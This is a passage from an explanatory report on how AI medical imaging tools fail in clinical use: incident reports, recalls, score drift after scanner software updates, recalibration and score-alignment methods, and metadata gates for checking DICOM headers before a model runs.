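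The injuries also came mostly from visible failures. In 23 of the 43 cases, the harm was extra X-ray exposure, usually because staff had to repeat a scan that had stopped halfway or produced unusable images.

One of the two deaths is closer to a silent failure. Somebody had set up an ultrasound machine with their own presets instead of the manufacturer's, and the images did not show signs of a leaking heart valve. Treatment came late and the patient died, although it is unclear from the report how much the delay contributed. It is also unclear whether machine learning played any part, because such reports rarely identify which component of a device was at fault. The other death was reported in an anonymous complaint about insulin-dosing software, and the manufacturer could not confirm the complaint.

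Mistakes in using a device were less common than faults in the device, but more often harmful. Ten of the 18 reports of such mistakes (56%) involved harm, compared with 33 of the other 248 reports (13%). Five of the 18 came from people who had used a home heart monitor during a heart attack and received the result "normal sinus rhythm". The monitor checks for irregular rhythms and cannot detect a heart attack, during which the rhythm may be normal. One person with a completely blocked artery put off going to hospital because of the result.

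The error is similar to running a model on the wrong exam, although this was not an imaging device. The software may have worked as designed, but the patient took its output as an answer to a question outside its intended use. Doctors can make the same mistake. The FDA has written to warn healthcare providers that they may not be aware of the intended use of software used to detect blocked large arteries in the brain, and that misuse could lead to missed diagnoses, injury or death.

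Larger and newer collections of reports have not made the answer much clearer. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. Of these, 594 (63%) concerned two non-imaging products, a laboratory device that identifies microbes and a blood-sugar meter. The only two reports classified as deaths concerned users of the meter, and the family members who reported them did not attribute the deaths to the device.

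*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 reports, of which 458 described malfunctions, 30 injuries and one a death. The reports concerned 36 devices, about 5% of those in the study. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) classified 108 of 429 reports (25%) as potentially related to AI. Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

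Babic and colleagues describe a patient whose HeartFlow analysis in January 2019 gave a false negative. The analysis uses a CT scan to estimate how well blood flows through the arteries of the heart. The patient later developed serious chest pain, a new scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for a procedure to examine the arteries. Without the chest pain, the error might have gone unnoticed. The company investigated and blamed an analyst's mistake, not the software.

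### Recalls and safety notices

A manufacturer issues a recall when it has to correct or withdraw a product. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) by August 2024. *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance*, an article in the trade publication Radiology Business, describes another count from November 2024, in which 60 of 950 devices had been the subject of 182 recalls, mostly for diagnostic or measurement errors.

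Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for problems with each device. Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had reports of use that differed from what the manufacturer expected, 11 had software problems and 10 had problems with their output. They conclude that usage problems most often triggered recalls, but the data show only that someone had reported such a problem with the device, not that it was the reason for the recall.

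The search found no incident report or safety notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. It may have missed some reports or notices because it relied on product names. Even so, a manufacturer can evidently discover a fault serious enough for a recall without any record of it in the incident databases.

Recalls show that exams are sometimes mixed up without warning. In one notice, the FDA describes a fault in AW Server, GE HealthCare's software for viewing scans. When a user selected a patient and opened a viewing program, it could show the previous patient's exam with no error message. A user who didn't notice could then interpret the wrong person's images. AW Server is not an AI model, and the FDA warns of possible misdiagnosis but gives no case of it in the part of the notice that describes the fault.

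A recall outside imaging involved patient injuries. Philips makes a portable heart monitor whose software is supposed to send dangerous heart rhythms to technicians for review. *FDA announces recall after Philips heart monitor software failed to send alerts* (Cardiovascular Business) reports that some of these events never reached the technicians between July 2022 and July 2024. The FDA associated the fault with 109 injuries and two deaths. The routing error lasted two years, even though a missing result should be easier to notice than a wrong one.

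### Why silent failures rarely become reports

A silent failure enters MAUDE only if someone notices that the result was wrong, connects the error with the software and decides that it is serious enough to report. Suppose a nodule model receives a lateral chest X-ray labelled as frontal and returns "no finding". If the radiologist sees the nodule anyway, the patient gets the right care and nobody has much reason to file a report. If the radiologist misses it too, the hospital may discover the cancer a year later and attribute the miss to human error, as in the scenario by Karraz and Shahin.

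The legal definition also excludes many failures. Babic and colleagues explain that manufacturers must report a malfunction only if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. When a model returns probabilities, it can be impossible to tell whether a single result was a malfunction. If the model gives a patient an 80% chance of disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that patient may be one of the 20% expected to be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but no report about an individual patient would reveal it. Gradual drift can likewise lower accuracy across thousands of exams without producing a single result that looks like an incident.

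Even when a failure is reported, the report often lacks the details needed to trace its cause. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports. All of them lacked the location of the event, and 32% also lacked the date. An investigator would need both to check whether a mislabelled preset or a new scanner was responsible. Research journals do not make up for this, because negative results from AI projects often go unpublished, as Stogiannos and colleagues note.

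A low number of reports therefore does not show that a device is safe. Babic and colleagues give the example of a patient-monitoring platform with only two reports, both of failures to send emergency alerts to the right people. A high number may simply mean that the manufacturer is more diligent about reporting. MAUDE also does not record how often anyone uses a device. Ten reports would be alarming for software that had read 1,000 scans, but much less so for software that had read ten million.

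The lack of reports is not evidence of hidden harm either. A wrong result injures a patient only if it changes what somebody does, and radiologists normally read the exam themselves. Sebin and Sebin describe a language model used in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers judged that it gave actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 consultations (7.8%), and in 67 of these the advice reached the final patient record. A later trial with 9,691 patients compared outcomes with and without the tool, so it could detect harm that nobody had reported. Yet it found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and the researchers attributed no serious harm to the tool.

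## What happens when a scanner, its software or the protocol changes?

A change to a scanner can alter a model's output even when every exam is correctly labelled and falls within the model's intended use. In the clearest documented case, a routine software update to the X-ray machines used for breast screening in Aberdeen roughly tripled the share of women whom an AI tool would have recalled for further tests.

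### Aberdeen: a preset threshold that did not fit

Researchers in Aberdeen ran Mia 2.0.1, a commercial tool from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 routine breast screening exams from April 2016 to March 2019. Each exam had four X-ray images, two of each breast. Two people had read every exam at the time, and a third had settled disagreements. The study was retrospective, so Mia's results did not cause anyone to be called back.

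Mia gives each exam a score between 0 and 1, and Kheiron had preset the decision threshold at 0.1117. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia flagged 438 of the 450 cancers found at screening, but it would also have recalled almost half of the women without cancer (specificity 52.7%).

This first problem had a different cause from the later jump in recalls. All five X-ray units in Aberdeen were the same model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had not previously evaluated Mia on that model and had calibrated Mia on other machines, including an older Hologic model.

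Mia still ranked the exams well. Given one woman with cancer and one without, chosen at random, it gave the woman with cancer the higher score about 95% of the time. This probability, called the area under the curve (AUC), does not depend on the threshold. But the threshold was wrong, so the researchers gave Kheiron a set of local exams with known outcomes, and the company calculated a new threshold of 0.2938.

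### The software update

The new threshold also exposed sudden, lasting jumps in Mia's recall rate on four of the five units, each on a different date. A change in the local population would probably have affected all the units at about the same time.

The jumps came from a software update to the X-ray units, not from a change to Mia. The image headers record each unit's software version, and the jumps coincided with the update from version 1.7 to version 1.8. Engineers had updated four of the units at different times, while the fifth, a mobile unit, stayed on the old version.

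Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% under version 1.7 and from 23.8% to 38.6% under version 1.8. The first human reader's monthly rate stayed between 2.5% and 7.9% throughout, and that reader's sensitivity and specificity were slightly higher after the update. The update included several enhancements that could have altered the images, but the researchers did not determine which affected Mia.

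The threshold of 0.2938 was a compromise between the two versions. The team replaced it with 0.2712 for images made under version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. An exam scoring 0.35 would lead to a recall under the old software but not under the new. Because the exams after the update included few cancers, the researchers added 35 more so that the second threshold would depend less on chance.

They then tested the pair of thresholds on 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used for calibration:

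| | Women recalled | Cancers flagged, of 303 found at screening |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 |
| First human reader | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 |

The repair avoided 16,033 recalls but made Mia miss 21 cancers it had previously detected. Most of the improvement came from correcting the original miscalibration, so the drop in recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0% does not measure the effect of the update. Mia's recall rate remained above the 9% that British standards allow for double reading with arbitration. Kheiron recommends combining Mia with a human reader.

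### Why a modest shift multiplies recalls

Scores can move without much change in their order. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 women attend screening, 10 of them have cancer, and the model recalls anyone with a score of 0.30 or more. A software update then adds 0.10 to every score.

| Score before the update | Score after the update | Women without cancer | Women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.19 | 500 | 0 |
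| 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.29 | 240 | 0 |
| 0.20 to 0.29 | 0.30 to 0.39 | 150 | 1 |
| 0.30 to 0.39 | 0.40 to 0.49 | 60 | 1 |
| 0.40 or more | 0.50 or more | 40 | 8 |

Before the update, the model recalls the 109 women in the bottom two rows. Afterwards it recalls 260, because the next row has moved above the threshold. Only one of the 151 additional women has cancer. The increase is large because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer, and many healthy women had scores just below the threshold.

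The AUC is unchanged because every woman keeps her place in the ranking. Raising the threshold to 0.40 would select the same 109 women. A real update changes some scores more than others, so some women would swap places and no new threshold would reproduce the old decisions exactly.

If the update had instead lowered every score by 0.10, the model would have recalled only 48 women and missed two cancers rather than one. Staff would have been less likely to complain about this change, because it would have reduced their work.

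### Scores that are too low

In a Swiss screening programme, the commercial tool ProFound AI gave lower scores to mammograms from one model of X-ray machine than to those from two others. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) report this in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, after running the tool on 22,673 exams. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median score was 10 on the Siemens machines, 8 on the GE machines and 3 on the Philips machines. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women.

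With a threshold of 23 for all exams, the tool flagged 23.5% of the Siemens exams and 5.0% of the Philips exams. It missed 16 of the 115 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Twelve of those 16 were on Philips images, which made up only a quarter of the exams. Someone who saw only the flag rates might have thought the tool worked best on the Philips machines.

Blum and colleagues then chose a separate threshold for each machine: 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. The overall share of flagged exams fell from 18.6% to 12.7%, and the number of missed screen-detected cancers fell from 16 to 14. The tool missed eight cancers on Philips images instead of 12, but four on Siemens images instead of two. Because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same exams, the results would probably be somewhat worse on new exams.

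Sensitivity on the Philips machines was still only 77.1%, compared with 87.8% for Siemens and 90.5% for GE. These figures also count cancers diagnosed within a year of a negative screen. Blum and colleagues judge the Philips result poor and suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the tool. But the estimate is based on only 35 cancers, and specificity was higher on the Philips images than on the others. A lower threshold might have found more of the cancers but caused more false alarms.

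The company told the researchers it had trained the tool mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the difference. The study compared different machines, not the same machine before and after a change. But a clinic that replaced a Siemens unit with a Philips one and kept the old threshold could expect a similar drop in scores.

### Google's tool in live screening

Later studies encountered the same problem while screening was under way. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's breast-screening AI on past exams of 115,973 women from five services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Its recall rate was 6.3% on the Hologic Lorad Selenia and 10.9% on the newer Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Aberdeen. Two different AI tools thus recalled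 too many women on the same newer machine, though differences between the women may explain part of the gap between the two rates for Google's tool.

The researchers then ran the tool on new exams at 12 screening sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024. The deployment covered 9,266 eligible cases from two screening services. It was silent, meaning the results did not influence anyone's care.

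Kelly and colleagues had set the thresholds using exams from around 2016. After about two weeks, they found that the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at the first service and 12.3% at the second, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. They wanted the AI's rate to be no more than two percentage points above that reader's, so they raised the thresholds. In the following weeks, the AI met this target at the first service, where its rate was 6.7%, but not at the second, where it was 10%. The human rate was 4.7% at both.

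*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, a company article by Xi and Golden (2026), describes a shift between historical training data and modern clinical data. The paper is more specific than the article and traces the excess recalls to thresholds based on old exams. The AI still ranked the images well, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the past and the live data. For the repair, the team changed the thresholds without retraining the network.

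New X-ray machines were only one likely cause. Human readers had also become more specific since 2016, especially at the second service, and the mix of cases had changed. The recall rate varied widely from week to week, which made drift hard to distinguish from chance. The whole deployment had only 73 screen-detected cancers, so the researchers could not have relied on sensitivity to detect the problem within two weeks.

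### GEMINI: pausing the updates

The Aberdeen findings also shaped GEMINI, a later study at the same screening service. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mia 3 assessed the exams of 10,889 women between February and October 2023. This time the results could affect care, because senior readers looked again at any exam for which Mia recommended a recall and the usual readers did not.

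The service paused all hardware and software changes to its X-ray machines during the study to protect the AI from another sudden shift, but the machines were already running version 1.10 by then. Kheiron advised recalibrating Mia before the study began. The team lacked the time and approvals to do so and used thresholds based on the earlier Aberdeen exams.

Mia recalled 14.6% of the women at the setting used for the extra review, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or the scanner software could explain the difference. Mia had also changed from version 2 to version 3, so comparing the two rates cannot isolate the scanner's effect.

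The extra alerts added a manageable amount of work. Senior readers reviewed 1,345 exams, spending 30 seconds or less on 63% of them, and recalled 55 women. Eleven of these women had cancers that the usual readers had not recalled. An imperfect threshold is less dangerous here than when the AI replaces a reader, because a person checks each additional alert and a low AI score does not cancel a human recall.

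Pausing updates is practical for a study of several months, but not for the whole life of a machine. De Vries and colleagues suggest that hospitals could also use realistic breast phantoms, which are artificial breasts used for test images. A hospital could image the same phantom before and after an update and compare the scores before the next patient arrives. The University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?* describes a larger trial, due to start in autumn 2025, that will test several AI tools and include 660,000 women across the UK.

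### Changes in CT

Hospitals can adjust CT settings in many ways that alter the image without changing the exam. A lower X-ray dose makes the image grainier. The reconstruction settings, which determine how the scanner turns its measurements into an image, can make the same scan smoother or sharper.

The artery-outlining model at Mayo Clinic failed visibly when it stopped on oversized scans from new CT scanners. If only the sharpness of the scans had changed, it could have finished normally but drawn a slightly different outline, which would have been much harder to notice.

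### A threshold for each software version

When a model still ranks exams well, the simplest repair is to set a separate threshold for each scanner and software version, leaving the underlying network unchanged. The hospital needs to know which scanner and software produced each image, and an alert on the software-version field can prompt staff to recheck the threshold.

Finding enough cancers to set a reliable threshold is the difficult part. Kheiron's calibration in Aberdeen included 200 confirmed cancers. At the local rate of about eight cancers per 1,000 screens, a service would need around 25,000 screens to collect that many after an update. The Aberdeen researchers doubted that many centres would have enough data or expertise to do the calibration themselves, and suggested a national system with representative test images.

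Published averages cannot replace this local check. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering 1.03 million screens and found no significant difference in recalls between screening with AI and ordinary double reading. That average is a poor guide to a particular clinic whose machines make the AI's scores unusually high or low.

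### Aligning the scores automatically

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) propose a repair that does not require any diagnoses (*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*). Their method converts each score from the new scanner to the score with the same rank in a reference set from before the change. Several of the researchers worked at Kheiron.

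In the invented example, 89.1% of women scored below 0.30 before the update, and the same share scored below 0.40 afterwards. The method therefore converts a new score of 0.40 to 0.30. In symbols, if F_old(s) and F_new(s) are the shares of exams that score below s before and after the change, the corrected score is:

corrected score = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

The inverse, F_old⁻¹, returns the old score for a given share. The conversion never changes the order of the exams, so the AUC stays the same. The original threshold also stays the same because the method adjusts the scores instead.

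Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method with a network whose threshold they had set on images from Hologic machines. They measured performance with Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. On images from IMS Giotto machines, alignment raised the index from 0.295 to 0.651. On Siemens and GE images, alignment barely changed the index but largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity.

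The team also simulated a software update by making mammograms sharper. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed abruptly, and alignment soon corrected it. The simulation processed mammograms from 250 women a week and based each correction on the previous two weeks. The correction therefore lags briefly, because in the first week after an update the method has only images from before the update to work with.

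Data from as few as 250 women imaged on the new scanner were enough to correct the balance. Results were close to their best with 500 women, a number many screening sites can image within days. Each scanner can have its own correction, so an update to one machine does not affect the scores from another.

### When alignment makes the problem worse

Alignment assumes that about the same proportion of patients have the disease before and after the change. Suppose the clinic in the invented example keeps the same scanner but starts examining women whose doctors have found a lump, and 200 of the next 1,000 women have cancer. The scores rise because more of the women have cancer. If the model still detects nine in ten cancers, it will flag about 180 of the 200.

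Automatic alignment would lower the higher scores as if they were an error, until only 109 of every 1,000 women were above the threshold, as before. Even if all 109 had cancer, the model would miss 91 of the 200 women with cancer. If disease became rarer instead, alignment would raise healthy women's scores to keep 109 of every 1,000 above the threshold.

Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unknown. If the new prevalence is known, the hospital can choose a reference set with the same proportion of disease. They also suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so somebody can look for other causes. Comparing the AI's recall rate with a human reader's, as Kelly and colleagues did, also offers some protection, because a real increase in cancer should raise both rates.

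A follow-up, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), addresses the choice of remedy by identifying what has changed. The method estimates the new prevalence from the model's scores, then selects old exams to match it. If the selected exams no longer differ from the new ones, a change in prevalence explains the shift. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and a further comparison of the scores shows whether prevalence has changed too.

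Tests of the method used chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. With 1,000 images, it recognised a change in prevalence alone in 95% of trials on average, and a change in both prevalence and the images in 85%. Misidentifying the change could lead to the wrong repair. The method also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, since both alter the images, but scanner records can help tell them apart. The abrupt jumps in Aberdeen were persuasive evidence of an effect from the updates because they began when each machine was updated, on a different date for each.

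Alignment also cannot restore information that the model has lost. If a new scanner blurs the small calcium deposits that a network uses to recognise some cancers, women with and without cancer may receive similar scores. Alignment can still reproduce the old recall rate, but the model will recall more women without cancer and miss more who have it, so a normal recall rate after alignment does not prove that the model still works.

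### Correcting the images or retraining the model

Another approach changes the images before they reach the model. *LUMINA* (2026) adjusts the brightness distribution of mammograms from different manufacturers, using only the part of each image that shows the breast. This improved performance across several tasks and types of network. Unlike score alignment, this correction can change how patients rank against each other, so it might recover some lost accuracy.

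A correction meant to remove differences between scanners can overfit to the images used to develop it. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) trained a small network to adjust the overall tones of mammograms, using images from only two of the four categories of breast density. As the network became more complex, performance improved on the validation images and fell on the test images. The density classifier even did better on the validation images than on images from its original scanner, a sign that the correction had adapted to those particular examples instead of just removing the difference between machines.

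If the images have changed too much for either repair, the developer may have to retrain the model. Kelly and colleagues expect adjusting the threshold to be enough for moderate drift, but say substantial changes in how images are acquired may require retraining.

Splitting an AI system into two networks can limit the retraining needed for a different scanner. In 2018, De Fauw and colleagues described a system from Google's DeepMind and London's Moorfields Eye Hospital that decides how urgently a patient needs referral. It uses optical coherence tomography (OCT), which makes cross-sectional images of the retina with light. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Ophthalmology*, the system's error rate was 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the hospital's two best retina specialists. One network outlined the tissues in the scan, and a second used the outlines to recommend a referral.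 For a different type of scanner, the team retrained only the first network.

Some models do not need this step. In *Validation of Deep Learning–Based Automatic Retinal Layer Segmentation Algorithms*, two networks trained on 25,728 retinal cross-sections from one type of OCT machine also performed well on scans from another, despite marked differences in brightness. However, outlining a tissue layer may depend less on absolute brightness than giving a cancer score does, so this result does not justify skipping the check for other tasks.

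Retraining or updating the AI also changes its scores, even if the scanner stays the same. AuntMinnieEurope reports on a Norwegian study that ran two versions of the breast-screening tool Transpara on the same 117,709 exams. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. But among 200 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, it lowered the score for 24 and raised it for 23. A threshold set for one combination of scanner software and AI version may therefore be wrong after either is updated.

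## Which errors can be caught by checking the exam's metadata?

A hospital can use a metadata gate to stop many unsuitable exams before they reach a model. The gate is a program that compares each exam's header with a written list of the model's requirements to determine whether the model should run. It can catch problems that show up in the header, such as a child's exam, a series in the wrong plane or a scanner with new software. An exam with an incorrect header still passes if that header meets the requirements.

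Some gates in clinical use have only a few rules. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* (Hawkins, Olson and colleagues, 2023) describes one at the University of California, San Francisco, for a model that detects hip fractures. An image went to the model if its header identified it as an X-ray, the exam description was "PELVIS" and the machine was one of a chosen set. The gate had no rule for age or view. Instead, a staff member checked each image's quality and relevance before the model's results reached the doctors testing the model.

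This check took about a minute per exam. The 13-week pilot covered 200 exams, so the work came to roughly 15 minutes a week. At Mayo Clinic's volume of 10,000 runs a week, it would take about 167 hours a week. A large hospital therefore needs rules that handle most exams without human review.

### What each field can rule out

| Field | What it can rule out | Usual source of the value | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
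| Modality | An MRI scan sent to a CT model | Scanner | High |
| Body part | An abdomen sent to a chest model | Preset or technologist | Low |
| View position | A side view sent to a model for frontal views | Preset or technologist | Low |
| Patient age | A child's exam sent to an adult model | Birth date in the booking system | High, if the technologist selected the right patient |
| Image type | Positioning images and some processed images | Scanner | High |
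| Slice thickness | Slices too thick or thin for the model | Scanner | High |
| Reconstruction kernel (the filter that makes a CT image smoother or sharper) | Images too smooth or sharp for the model | Scanner | High, but names differ between makers |
| Contrast agent | A scan with dye sent to a model for scans without it | Preset or technologist | Low |
| Greyscale convention | An image that the model would read as a negative | Scanner | High |
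| Image orientation | A series in the wrong plane | Scanner | High |
| Scanner model | A machine on which nobody has tested the model | Scanner | High |
| Software version | An untested version of the scanner's software | Scanner | High |

The most trustworthy metadata values are those the scanner needs to make the image or calculates while making it. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.2 2024c* (2024), part of the DICOM standard published by a US manufacturers' association, includes a form on which manufacturers declare the source of each value. Its CT example marks slice thickness, orientation, image type and anatomical region as "generated" by the device, although scanners often copy the region from a preset.

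People can misread even a reliable field if they take its terms at face value. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2026c* (2026) uses the image type "AXIAL" for every cross-sectional CT image, including coronal slices (which divide front from back) and sagittal slices (which divide left from right). A rule that accepts only "AXIAL" images therefore excludes positioning images, which have the type "LOCALIZER", but not coronal or sagittal series.

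The image-type field can also be misleading on scanners that measure X-rays at several energies. Their software can subtract a material, such as the iodine in contrast dye, to produce an image that resembles a scan without dye. This image may have the same "original" and "primary" entries as an ordinary scan, so the gate also has to read the further entry in the field that identifies it.

Kernel names need a translation list, because one manufacturer may call a sharp kernel "BONE" while another uses a code such as "H60s". For X-ray and CT images, the two common settings of the greyscale field are MONOCHROME1, where the lowest pixel values are white, and MONOCHROME2, where they are black. If the setting differs from the one the model requires, the software can invert the image instead of rejecting it.

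The standard also allows some useful fields to be missing or empty. Every CT image must have an image type, but the kernel is optional. For one kind of X-ray, NEMA's *C.8 Modality Specific Modules*, from an older edition of the standard, requires the body-part and view fields but allows them to be blank.

### A gate for a bleed detector

Suppose a hospital buys a model that looks for bleeding on adult head CT scans made without contrast dye. Its engineers might write the following rules, with invented limits:

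| Check | Run | Reject | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | CT | Anything else | Blank |
| Age | 18 or over | Under 18 | Blank |
| Body part and exam description | Both give the head | Both give another part | They disagree, or one is blank |
| Image type | Original cross-section | Positioning image, or a material subtracted | Unfamiliar entry |
| Orientation | Within 30° of axial | More than 30° from axial | Blank |
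| Slice thickness | 2.5 to 5 mm | Outside this range | Blank |
| Kernel | On the list of soft-tissue kernels | On the list of bone kernels | Unlisted or blank |
| Contrast field and description | Field blank, description "without contrast" | Both indicate dye | Any other combination |
| Scanner model and software version | On the tested list | None | New combination |

The gate applies the rules to each series, and a single "reject" excludes the series. If there is no "reject" but at least one "ask", a technologist decides. The model runs only if every check gives "run". When no series qualifies, the worklist should show "not analysed", because a radiologist could mistake a blank entry for "no finding". The radiologist reads the exam as usual while the technologist decides, because a patient who may have a bleed cannot wait.

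A 71-year-old woman's exam after a fall contains four series: a positioning image, 5 mm axial slices with a soft-tissue kernel, 1 mm slices with a bone kernel, and coronal slices. The gate correctly runs the model on the 5 mm slices and rejects the other three series.

The next patient is a boy of nine. His scan meets every other requirement, but the gate rejects it because of his age.

A scan has "NECK" in the body-part field but "CT head without contrast" as its description, so the gate holds it for a technologist. The technologist opens the images, sees a head scanned with a neck preset, and releases the scan to the model.

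The last patient is a 34-year-old woman injured in a car crash. The staff scan her chest with contrast dye and then scan her head a few minutes later, using the standard preset for a head scan without dye. The contrast field is blank and the description is "CT head without contrast", so the gate runs the model. But dye from the chest scan is still in her blood vessels. Dye and fresh blood both look bright on CT, so the model might mistake a vessel for a bleed or miss a thin bleed beside a vessel. It returns an ordinary score in either case.

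### Calculating the plane of a slice

The orientation rule uses the orientation field rather than the series name. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2024c* (2024) defines this field as the directions of the image's first row and first column relative to the patient. Each direction has three numbers, one each for the right-to-left, front-to-back and feet-to-head axes.

The cross product of the two directions points straight out of the slice. For a row direction r and a column direction c, it is:

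r × c = (r₂c₃ − r₃c₂, r₃c₁ − r₁c₃, r₁c₂ − r₂c₁)

If the rows run towards the patient's left, (1, 0, 0), and the columns run towards the back, (0, 1, 0), their cross product is (0, 0, 1). This vector points from feet to head, so the slice is axial. If the columns run towards the feet instead, (0, 0, −1), the cross product is (0, 1, 0), which points from front to back, so the slice is coronal.

Head scan slices are often tilted. With a 20° tilt, the column direction might be (0, 0.94, −0.34), which gives a cross product of (0, 0.34, 0.94). This vector is 20° from the body's long axis, within the example's 30° limit, so the scan passes. A rule that accepted only (0, 0, 1) would reject this valid scan.

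The calculation depends on the technologist manually entering whether the patient is lying head first or feet first. A mistake can swap left and right in the coordinates, but this check would not reveal the swap because an axial slice would still be classified as axial. The plane also does not identify the body part, since an axial slice of the chest gives the same result as one of the head.

Slice positions can reveal missing images. NIPY's *Defining the DICOM orientation* explains that each image records the coordinates of its upper left corner. If the positions along the body are 0, 5, 10, 20 and 25 mm, the slice at 15 mm is missing, along with any small bleed visible only there. A slice count in the header may be out of date if a slice was lost during transfer.

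A fixed program suits this arithmetic better than a general-purpose AI model. *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (2026) asked several such models to accept a pair of CT series only if both covered the same length of the body with no missing slices. The models received images, a header summary or both, and the summary was sometimes false. Their decisions could change when the same images and metadata were delivered in a different way.

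### Comparing records that should agree

The order, exam description, scanner protocol and radiologist's report all describe the same exam, so a mismatch between them may reveal an error. If the order is for a head CT but the scanner used an abdominal protocol, someone should look at the images before the model runs.

Agreement between metadata fields is limited evidence that they are correct, because hospital systems copy values from one record to another. A description may come from the order, and one preset can fill in both the protocol name and the body part. If the technologist selects the wrong patient, the name, age and order can all match each other but belong to someone other than the person scanned.

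The records for the crash patient's head scan agree because nobody ordered contrast for that scan. A useful extra rule would check the patient's other exams from that day and refer the scan to a person if an earlier one used contrast. The radiologist's report is more independent because the radiologist has seen the images, but it usually arrives after the model has run. Staff can still use reports to find past mistakes, for example by searching for exams that the gate accepted as head scans but whose reports describe a neck.

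Combining two fields can expose an error that neither shows alone. *Q-Bot* (Nagy, Krizsan and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of a program that checked headers every day at two nuclear medicine departments in Hungary. The program calculated body mass index (BMI) from height and weight and gave a warning if the result was below 15 or above 50. It also recalculated the check digit in each patient's identity number.

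One cause of errors was that screens and forms mixed metric and other units. Suppose a man who is 1.75 m tall weighs 80 kg, or 176 pounds, and a technologist enters 176 in the kilogram field. His BMI comes out at 57 instead of 26, and the program gives a warning. The same mistake for a 60 kg woman who is 1.70 m tall gives a BMI of about 46, which is within the limits, so the program gives no warning.

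Over almost 11 months, the departments found discrepancies in 623 of 9,204 scans. Staff corrected 156 before a doctor read the images. They could not correct the other 467, because only typing errors can be fixed after a scan. If a patient has received the wrong amount of radioactive tracer, for example, changing the header does not help. Daily checks worked because doctors there usually read scans more than 24 hours after they were taken. A bleed detector must return results within minutes, so its gate must check each exam on arrival.

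### Alerts when the scanner changes

The gate can detect a software update by storing the last version number from each scanner and comparing it with the number in each new exam. An alert when the number changed would have given Aberdeen the date of each unit's update before anyone had to explain the jump in recalls. Holding every exam after an update would overwhelm the staff, so the gate should send one alert per update to the people responsible for the AI, who can decide whether to pause the model while they recheck its threshold.

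Cook and colleagues describe similar alerts at Mayo Clinic, which staff receive when a new scanner model appears or a numerical setting falls outside its previous range. The numerical alerts matter because a hospital can change a protocol without changing the software version. A protocol change that keeps settings within their previous range triggers neither alert.

A new scanner does not always need to be excluded. Mayo's artery-outlining model could still process some scans from the photon-counting CT machines, so the team excluded only images larger than 512 × 512 pixels and slices thinner than 0.5 mm, although a rule excluding every scan from those machines would have been easier to write.

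### Finding exams that the model never received

A gate can also stop exams that it should pass. Before Mayo expanded its monitoring in 2024, the AI team often learned about missing results from radiologists who were waiting for them. The weekly run counts that exposed the renamed MRI series also showed that a prostate-outlining model had stopped running. A change elsewhere in the computer system had broken the routing. Checking the series descriptions against the rule would not have found the fault, because they still matched.

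Run counts are less useful for very rare or very common exams. One Mayo model runs about four times a week. If its exams arrive at random, about one week in 55 will have no runs even when everything works. Another model runs more than 8,000 times a week, so losing all the exams from one small scanner might look like ordinary variation.

A more precise method is to list every exam that should have had a result and account for each one. Suppose the booking system shows 200 head CT exams in a week and the model has returned 180 results. The gate's log shows that it rejected 14 of the others and is holding four for a technologist. The remaining two have no entry in the log, so somebody needs to find out what happened to them.

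The list of expected exams should not come from the same field as the routing rule. If both search for "CT head" and a technologist renames the exam "CT brain", the exam is not sent to the model and is not flagged as missing. Orders are a better source for the list, but they are imperfect. Two of Mayo's models run only if the radiologist selects a protocol that includes the necessary series, so a doctor can order the analysis and never receive it.

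### Standard names and standard requests

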